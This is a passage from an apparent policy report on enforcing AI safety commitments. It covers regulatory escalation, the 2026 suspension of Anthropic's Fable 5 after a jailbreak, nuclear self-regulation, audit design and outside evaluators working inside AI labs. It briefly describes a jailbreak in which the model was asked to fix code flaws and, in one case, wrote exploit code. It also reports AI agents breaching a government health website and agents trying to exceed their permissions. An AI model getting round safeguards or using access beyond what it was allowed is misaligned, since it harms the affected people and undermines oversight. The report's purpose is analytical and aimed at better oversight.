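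The regulator can reduce this problem by applying the ladder to the company rather than to each model separately. If the results for one model are still missing, enforcement for the next release should begin at the step the company had already reached. Fixed dates also help, but only if the company cannot postpone them by filing an appeal. A court might reasonably insist on hearing the company before a long suspension, so the law could allow a short suspension first, with a quick hearing during it.

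#### No severe step exists

Without the suspension, a fine has to exceed the full cost of the delay. California's maximum fine is far too small for that, and a company aware of this could also ignore the earlier steps. Even where the law permits a suspension, officials may hesitate to suspend a model that many customers depend on.

Even where the powers exist, they may belong to different bodies. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, observe that enforcement is often split between regulators who struggle to coordinate. In the United States, one agency might investigate a false statement about testing, a state attorney general might impose the fine, and a purchasing office might cancel the contract. Unless they agree in advance on the order in which they will act, the company cannot tell what will follow a warning, and the warning loses most of its deterrent effect.

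A weak regulator can ask others to put pressure on companies. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, describes how banks, insurers, customers and campaigners can penalise a company that the government cannot fine heavily enough. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggests letting whistleblowers bring cases themselves and keep 25% of the penalty. But 25% of a $1 million fine is $250,000, far less than the value of the shares Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI, so bounties work best where fines are already large.

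#### The regulator mistakes inability for unwillingness

A missed deadline looks the same whether the company ignored it or could not find qualified testers. Baldwin and Black argue that regulators should respond to how a company works and how it understands its situation, not only to its attitude. The official should use the phone call at the start of the ladder to find out which happened, for example by asking whom the company approached, when, and what it offered to pay.

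A company that cannot find testers has an excuse for late test results, but not for releasing the model without them. It can still wait, so if it releases the model anyway, the regulator can treat that as a choice. The exception is a company that will run out of money if it waits. In that case, a short loan or a limited release to a few customers may be better than a penalty.

#### The company withdraws its promise

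As long as the promise is voluntary, the company can escape the ladder by withdrawing it.

Braithwaite proposes a second pyramid, for the industry as a whole. The government begins by letting companies regulate themselves. If they abuse this, it requires them to write their own rules and enforces those rules, as California now does with safety frameworks. The next step is detailed rules with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and the last is detailed rules with automatic penalties. The trigger for moving up could be a number set in advance, such as two of the six leading developers having withdrawn the promise or released a model without test results in the past year. Companies that keep the promise would then have a reason to press the others to do the same, since all of them would face the stricter rules. But moving up requires a legislature to act, which may take longer than all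 the escalation steps for a single company combined.

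## What changes when there are few companies

Braithwaite's second pyramid depends on companies pressing one another to behave, because a stricter rule would affect them all. This is easier for six companies than for six thousand. But a government with only six companies to regulate may find some of its penalties harder to use.

### What small numbers help

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group is more likely than a large one to obtain something that benefits all its members, because each member's share of the benefit is larger. Suppose a shared laboratory for testing AI models would cost $100 million and be worth $1.2 billion to the industry, divided equally among the companies.

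| Companies in the industry | Each company's share | Would one company gain by paying for the laboratory alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $200 million | Yes, $100 million |
| 12 | $100 million | It would break even |
| 100 | $12 million | No, it would lose $88 million |

Companies in the first row still have a reason to free ride, since each would prefer another to pay. Olson expected the largest member of a group to bear more than its share of the cost while the smaller ones benefited. In the earlier example of six developers facing a law, two could free ride on the other four, or nobody might test at all.

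Having few companies also makes it easier to tell who broke a promise. If one releases a powerful model without publishing test results, everyone knows whose model it is, and rivals employ people who can find its flaws. This applies only to conduct that outsiders can see, so a skipped internal test is no harder to hide when there are few companies.

Finally, one company's accident can damage all the others. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. On 10 November the government published the findings of a review of the incident and announced plans for mandatory safety rules. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the rules would cover every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report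 incidents quickly, or face "significant penalties". Anthropic and Google therefore have a direct interest in how carefully OpenAI contains its agents.

### What small numbers harm

A regulator that closes one factory out of thousands barely affects supply. Suspending one of six AI developers could interrupt work at hospitals, banks and government offices, and would send its customers to the other five. If the suspension became permanent, the remaining companies would be larger and harder to penalise.

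The regulator also comes to depend on the companies it oversees for information and trained staff, and for its budget if the industry funds it. If six companies pay equally, expelling one would cut that budget by about 17%. The same few officials and executives meet repeatedly, which can help them trust each other but makes regulatory capture more likely. If all six companies insist that a test is impractical, the regulator may have nobody else with the experience to contradict them.

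The other danger is that the leading companies, even if they mean well, write joint standards that shut out smaller rivals. A $20 million certification process costs 0.03% of annual revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but 10% for one earning $200 million.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government briefly forced a leading developer to take its best models off the market. This shows that a government can use severe measures against such a company, although in this case it wasn't punishing a broken promise.

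Anthropic had launched two models a few days earlier. Mythos 5 was the more capable, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. The department used its export powers, which, as TechCentral points out, lawmakers had designed for physical goods, not online services.

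The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not check every user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not formally require a general shutdown. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had found only minor, previously known weaknesses that other companies' public models could also find. TechCentral adds that in one case the model wrote code to exploit a flaw.

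The two sides then negotiated.

- 26 June: The department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations.
- 30 June: It withdrew the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5, 19 days after the order.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the filter. Anthropic expected it to block harmless programming requests more often too, according to Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

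The government was therefore able to act, and Anthropic obeyed at once. But the case does not show that officials could keep such a measure in place for months or apply it to all of a company's models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the shutdown was expensive for Anthropic and that critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. The shutdown may have ended quickly because the new filter had solved the problem or because the government wanted a way out, and the two sides' public statements do not make clear which.

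The suspension is also a poor example of how to secure safety commitments. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. If so, the government suspended the model even though Anthropic had done the kind of outside testing that developers promise. Anthropic also said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

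A penalty encourages testing only if testing makes the penalty less likely. If a suspension would cost a company *L*, and testing costs *C*, a company that decides by calculation will test when

(chance of suspension without testing − chance with testing) × *L* > *C*

In the earlier ladder, a 13-day suspension cost the imaginary company $2.3 billion, and the four-week delay for testing cost $100 million. Suppose the chance of suspension is 10% without testing and 8% with it. Testing then saves the company an expected $46 million, which is less than the delay costs. To be worth the delay, testing would have to lower the chance of suspension by more than 4.3 percentage points. If a government suspends models unpredictably, every developer can fear suspension and still have no reason to test.

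Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official quoted by Johnson, said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law.

Smaller restrictions may be easier to use. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Like the partial release of Mythos 5, this kept the model away from most users without cutting off customers who already relied on it. A law could include this kind of limited release as a step between a fine and a full suspension.

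### How nuclear operators policed one another

American nuclear power is the usual example of a small industry that policed itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because the public judged the whole industry by its worst operator.

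The institute combined several kinds of pressure:

- Peer inspection: Teams that included staff from other companies' plants spent about two weeks at a site, then returned roughly every two years. They looked for good practice as well as breaches of the law.
- Ratings: The institute graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5.
- Embarrassment: At a private annual meeting, the institute's president showed the chief executives how every plant had scored, by name. An executive with a bad plant had to sit among colleagues who knew it could harm them.
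- Insurance: The industry's mutual insurer, which the companies themselves own, took the ratings into account in its premiums.
- Government: The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its own inspectors at the plants and could shut them down.

The companies also had a financial link that AI developers lack. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute.

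The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that the institute needed the government, because other companies' disapproval was not enough by itself. For years the institute criticised the way Philadelphia Electric ran the plant, and the company did little. In 1987 the commission learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close, which stopped it from earning money. The institute then told the company bluntly that its management was to blame, and the company's top two executives soon left.

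The system also depended on secrecy. Plant managers could be frank with visiting engineers because the institute did not publish its reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. Outsiders therefore could not use the ratings to check which companies had kept their promises.

### Did the institute make plants safer?

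American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. No American commercial reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since.

It is difficult to tell how much of this the institute caused. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare. The government also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after the accident. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed.

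Ownership also changed, as states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few companies bought many of the nuclear plants. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10% after these changes. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse when these plants changed hands, and may have improved. Some of the later progress may therefore have come from owners who had more to gain from keeping a plant running without interruption.

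The institute also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both the institute and the government had inspected the plant over the years without finding the damage.

David Victor, a professor of public policy, argues in the Los Angeles Times that the institute has made the industry safer and improved its economic performance. He sits on its advisory board, so he knows it well but is not neutral. The institute probably helped, because it let operators learn from each other's mistakes and gave executives a reason to act on those lessons, though nobody has convincingly measured the size of the effect.

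### Nuclear operators and AI developers compared

| Condition | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong. An accident at one plant threatened all of them. | Partial. One company's accident can bring rules for all, but its customers can move to a rival. |
| Willingness to share secrets | High, because most companies served separate areas. | Low for model designs, higher for ways of attacking models. |
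| A credible regulator | A federal agency with inspectors on site and power to close a plant. | Several state laws, European fines and a federal government that acts unpredictably. |
| Race pressure | Little. A company could not take another's customers by restarting a reactor early. | Severe. A month's lead can win customers and investors. |

The most important difference is the pressure to race. An accident at one nuclear company hurt the others, but the companies were rarely rivals. AI developers share that exposure to accidents and also compete with each other. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj writes that if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Interdependence gave nuclear operators a reason to restrain the worst among them, but it can lead AI developers to copy the most reckless firm.

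AI companies can still share some kinds of safety information. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. A company can describe an attack without revealing how its model works. Lending staff to inspect a rival would be harder, and Victor expects few firms to part with key employees or risk their trade secrets. He suggests that an independent body offering good pay could recruit engineers who care about the problem.

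Victor also says that the US government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly. The Fable 5 order showed that it can intervene, but companies have little idea what would prompt it to do so again, whereas the nuclear institute was backed by a regulator with known rules. Congress has not created a more predictable threat of intervention. Bipartisan bills would require audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none had become law by late November 2026.

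The nuclear case therefore supports a joint body through which AI companies learn from each other's incidents. It gives much less support for trusting that body to block the release of a finished model. Victor similarly distinguishes helping firms learn about new risks, which the institute does, from imposing rules and penalties.

### The plan for an AI standards body

The main proposal of 2026 was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and a government agency oversees it.

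Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July. He has since given up running Google's AI work but remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under his plan, companies would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. He also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if needed, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026).

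In the design TechCentral describes, the companies would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. Hassabis thought companies would want to take part partly because being tested would mark them as important.

The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the proposal, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point". Under it, paid specialists could test several companies' models in the same way, and because the rule would apply to all of them, no developer would lose a month's sales to a rival while waiting for results. The proposal could also have made the Fable 5 dispute more orderly, with published tests before release and an agreed process for fixing flaws afterwards. But the government would have kept its export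 powers and could still have acted on its own.

#### Status in December 2026

The plan became weaker over the following months. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

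The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as it was tentatively named, would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

They also wanted it to turn their own safety promises into testable criteria, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, an account of the same report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. That would address the vague wording that makes many commitments hard to score. But the companies were still discussing whether the body would test models itself or only write the standards.

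The three companies had not announced a launch by early December. The six companies that signed the September accord had promised the White House minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a government statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That promise also covers Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but it is separate from the three companies' plan.

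#### The cartel objection

Smaller companies fear that the leading ones will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but according to Taha, in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*, he disputes who should write the rules, which companies get a say and whom the rules serve.

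*Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central blog post that makes the same objection, reports that the FTC's chairman has also described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors.

Gomez has an interest of his own. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so a demanding standard would require more change at Cohere than at Anthropic. His objection is still reasonable. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals for good reason, and an agreement to delay releases might protect the public or only the companies' prices.

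Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would help with costs, but a company would lose it when it reached the frontier and first became a serious competitor. Other protections could include giving smaller companies votes, publishing the reason for each standard, and charging for tests in proportion to revenue. A standard that specifies which risk to test is also less likely to exclude a rival than one that requires a particular committee or a minimum number of staff.

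#### The case for a statutory agency

Other critics think a private body would be too weak. Dario Amodei, whose company is helping to set it up, argued in June for a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues in remarks reported by TechCentral that a standard companies are free to ignore is "only a suggestion". He says comparable international bodies in finance worked because countries and banks that ignored their standards suffered for it.

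FINRA's example supports this criticism. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. FINRA also has more than 3,000 members, so it can manage without any one of them. An AI body with three founding companies, no legal powers and no government oversight would lack both advantages. If it expelled OpenAI, OpenAI could keep selling its models, and the body would lose perhaps a third of its income.

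Membership is also a problem. The three founders have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. If only they joined the body, it could truthfully report that its members were safer than other developers, but this would be another selection effect. Meta and xAI could still release models without the body's tests, and if they did, its members would have a reason to relax their own standards.

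Australia has chosen to legislate, with a regulator that would enforce penalties. But it had not published a draft law by November, and it must still decide which companies to cover. The two approaches can also work together. A private body could write and test the standards now, and a legislature could later make membership compulsory and give an agency power over companies that fail to meet them. Until then, a government should treat the body's certificates as evidence about a company and keep its own power to inspect.

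### What six companies can teach

Most of the evidence on rules, incentives and culture programmes comes from studies of hundreds or thousands of workplaces. Those studies estimate averages, and any one AI company may be far from average. A single chief executive can also change how an AI company behaves, and that company makes up a sixth of the industry.

Penalties can also work differently in a small industry. A fine against one of 217 paper mills does little for the other 216, whereas suspending one of six AI developers gives the other five a chance to win its customers. The suspension then affects the industry through competition between the developers as well as through each one's own reaction to the penalty.

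With so few companies, even an ideal experiment would provide only weak evidence. Suppose a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for extra audits and then ranked all six by how well they kept their promises. The most favourable result would be for the three audited companies to take the top three places. But that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the audits did nothing, so researchers would regard it as only borderline evidence.

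A lack of disasters also proves little. If six companies operate for five years, that makes 30 company-years. Suppose each had a 2% chance of causing a disaster every year. The chance of seeing no disaster in that time would be

0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 55%

Even if the risk of a disaster were 9.5% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. A government that waited for disasters before judging whether commitments worked would learn very slowly, and only after serious harm had occurred.

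Researchers can learn more by studying each release decision than by treating each company as a single case. If each of the six companies releases a model every two months, there are 36 releases a year, each with test dates, warnings and a decision to go ahead. A regulator could choose 18 at random for a detailed, unannounced audit and check whether developers kept their promises more often after the scheme began, when they knew an audit was possible. It could also compare the audit findings with the companies' own reports. Releases by the same company resemble each other, so 36 releases provide less evidence than 36 independent cases, but still much more than six cases would.

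A company may have dozens of near misses a year in which an agent tries to exceed its permissions and a safeguard stops it. If companies count these cases in the same way, the counts can also show whether safeguards are improving long before anyone could detect a change in the number of disasters.

Researchers can also judge a rule's effect more easily if they collect evidence before it starts. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, so researchers could record in 2027 how often developers use outside testers and how much time those testers get. Nobody collected such evidence before the White House commitments of 2023, which is one reason their effect is hard to judge.

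A single case, the suspension of Fable 5, is enough to disprove the claim that the US government would never take a leading model off the market. It does not show how often the government would do so, or whether the threat makes companies more careful. To study the second question, investigators can look inside one company for signs that the threat affected its decisions, such as a memo that mentions the possible penalty, followed by a longer test and a later release date. If the memos never mention the penalty and the release dates do not move, the threat probably had little influence at that company.

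## What changes when the companies know more than the regulator

Auditing randomly chosen releases helps only if the auditors understand what they find. An AI developer knows more about its models than any official does, so it can design better safeguards than an official could prescribe, but it can also pass off a weak safeguard as a strong one.

Suppose a regulator wants to stop people from using a model to develop biological weapons. It could prescribe a filter for dangerous requests or let the company design its own. With invented figures, the possible filters are:

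| Filter | Cost | Dangerous requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The one the regulator would prescribe | $10 million | 60% |
| The best one the company could design | $10 million | 95% |
| The cheapest one that looks respectable | $1 million | 30% |

A company that cares only about cost will build the cheapest filter if the inspector cannot tell it from the best one. The public then gets less protection than the regulator's mediocre design would have given it. Now let *d* be the chance that the inspector recognises a weak filter and makes the company install its best one. The average protection is

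*d* × 95% + (1 − *d*) × 30%

which exceeds 60% only if *d* is above 46%. An inspector who spots one weak filter in three gets the average up to about 52%, so prescribing the mediocre filter would still be better.

A management-based rule therefore needs someone competent to check the company's plan. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report calls this combination of planning and checking "trust but verify", and also values California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Legislating early may entrench a bad rule, but waiting leaves people exposed, so it helps to make companies disclose what they know in the meantime.

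Aircraft and bank regulators had decades more experience than any AI regulator has, and things still went badly wrong in both fields when they relied on the companies' expertise.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do all the work and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority when the company developed the 737 MAX. Boeing selected and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

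Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. An early design could move the horizontal surface on the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, which Boeing later raised to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know how far Boeing had extended it, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

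An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about the MCAS software in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with one another. The people best placed to put the fragments together worked for Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents who did certification work perceived potential "undue pressure". In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

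The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone does not explain the accidents. The FAA lost track of a design change that made an earlier assessment obsolete, and the employees who could have told the agency depended on Boeing for their careers. In December 2020, Congress addressed both problems with a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in who does certification work, and banned interference with the people who do it.

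An AI model changes after outsiders have tested it. If a developer later gives the model access to email and bank accounts, an assessment of the earlier version may no longer apply. The developer should have to tell the assessors about such changes, and the assessors should be able to reopen their assessment.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not immediately bankrupt them. The Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks with approved models use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. A bank lending €100 million at the full risk weight needed €8 million of capital. If its model halved that weight, it needed only €4 million and could use the rest to make more loans.

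Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual German loans to find out what banks did with this freedom. German banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's model with loans still under the older, standardised rules.

According to a working version by Behn and colleagues, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. A bank that expected 2% of its borrowers to default would have seen 2.5% to 3% default. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans but lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests the banks knew the loans were risky.

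Behn and colleagues found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it, a pattern that random error would not produce. Honest mistakes could still explain some of the underestimates, since default rates are hard to predict and the financial crisis began soon after the change. Large banks also gained at the expense of smaller ones, which shows how a rule that rewards expertise can favour the biggest companies.

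German supervisors had to approve the models before banks could use them. Approval did not prevent the underreporting, because a model contains many judgements that are each defensible, and a bank can make all of them in the way that lowers its reported risk. The loans also took time to go bad. In a policy brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Behn, Haselmann and Vig recommend simpler and more transparent rules. One such rule is a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however safe the bank thinks they are. But it requires as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, so it works better as a minimum alongside other rules than as a replacement for them.

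An AI regulator could set a similar minimum, for example by requiring 30 days of outside testing for every model above a certain size, even if the developer considers the model harmless. The developer could design additional tests, but it could not use its own risk estimate to avoid the required ones.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

One way to check an expert company is to hire an outside auditor. The best evidence on how to do this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

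Under the existing system, auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

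The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Their results for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, show that auditors had been cheating by reporting many readings just inside the legal limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

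| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

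Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

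The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers think some parts would fail alone. Higher pay without repeat checks, for example, would still let an auditor take money from the plant for a clean report.

The regulator's power to punish also mattered. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty. An honest audit of an AI developer would probably change less if nobody could act on it.

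### Designing an AI auditor

Imagine an auditor that earns $2 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a critical report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, honesty costs it

40% × 5 × $2 million = $4 million

Repeat checks could deter the auditor from writing a false report. But if they have a 20% chance of exposing one, the auditor must stand to lose more than $20 million if exposed. A large accounting firm could lose that much, but a small specialist with no other client has only $10 million of business to lose, so the threat of losing its accreditation would not be enough. If a public body instead chose the auditor and paid it a fixed fee, the auditor would lose no money by writing a critical report.

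Developers could still fund the audits through a compulsory levy, as long as they had no control over who received the money. Random selection would be harder to copy, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can test a leading AI model, and they specialise in different risks. A public body could instead choose an auditor for its skill and reject any that does other business with the developer.

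An auditor also needs enough access to find problems that the company did not mention. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reviewers can learn a lot from these, but the company controls all three. Employee-level access would let reviewers search for evidence themselves.

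Competent reviewers with limited access can still find weak arguments. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey about how employees used the company's models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing. An official without research experience might have accepted the survey without examining its methods. But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

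The full audit should go to a regulator, because the Gujarat plants cut their pollution when someone who could punish them was likely to see accurate readings. The public version can omit trade secrets and instructions that would help attackers. If the company can also remove material from the regulator's copy, the regulator again has to rely on what the company chooses to tell it.

Checking the auditor is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Desai, whose own firm sells AI audits, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the AI auditors. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a week apart should get similar readings, but few measurements in AI evaluation are this reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings in which researchers tested the model.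 Two honest teams could therefore disagree about whether a model is safe.

A second team can check simpler things, such as whether the first team ran its reported tests on the released version, and can repeat a sample of those tests. Duflo and colleagues mention another possibility from economic theory, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could ask a developer's engineers to build a hidden fault into a test version of a model. Auditors who miss several such faults should not certify the real model.

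### Audits required by law

Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers that have revenues above $500 million and train the most powerful models. The National Law Review reports that the auditors will check whether a developer complies with its safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

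Giving officials the full report is the right choice. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for ordinary financial audits, Illinois will recreate the conflict of interest that undermined audits in Gujarat. A compliance audit also checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The auditors should report separately on whether the framework would control the risks it names.

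California's 2026 laws cover independent verification and the registration of auditors. A register would let the public see who the auditors are, and it could help officials exclude incompetent ones. Registration would not be enough by itself, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified and many still invented readings. The state would also need to repeat some of the auditors' work and remove those who fail these checks.

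Congress could change these plans. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits under a uniform national standard. National rules could spare developers overlapping audits, but they could also replace a state requirement with a weaker one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Without waiting for these laws, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The arrangements they announced that autumn differ considerably. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes Anthropic's terms. AI blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms given by OpenAI and its assessors, which include the research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce.

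| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Selected models, results of alignment tests and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and can ask for removals only in set categories, such as customer data and model designs | OpenAI can ask for removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models used only inside the company |

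METR can also describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals. That makes unreasonable removals embarrassing for Anthropic, though readers still have to trust METR's description.

Apollo faces a tighter restriction on what it hears from staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors can speak to freely, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Other employees can approach an assessor, but the assessor must involve OpenAI before they talk in depth. An employee who wants to report a skipped test may therefore reasonably decide to keep quiet.

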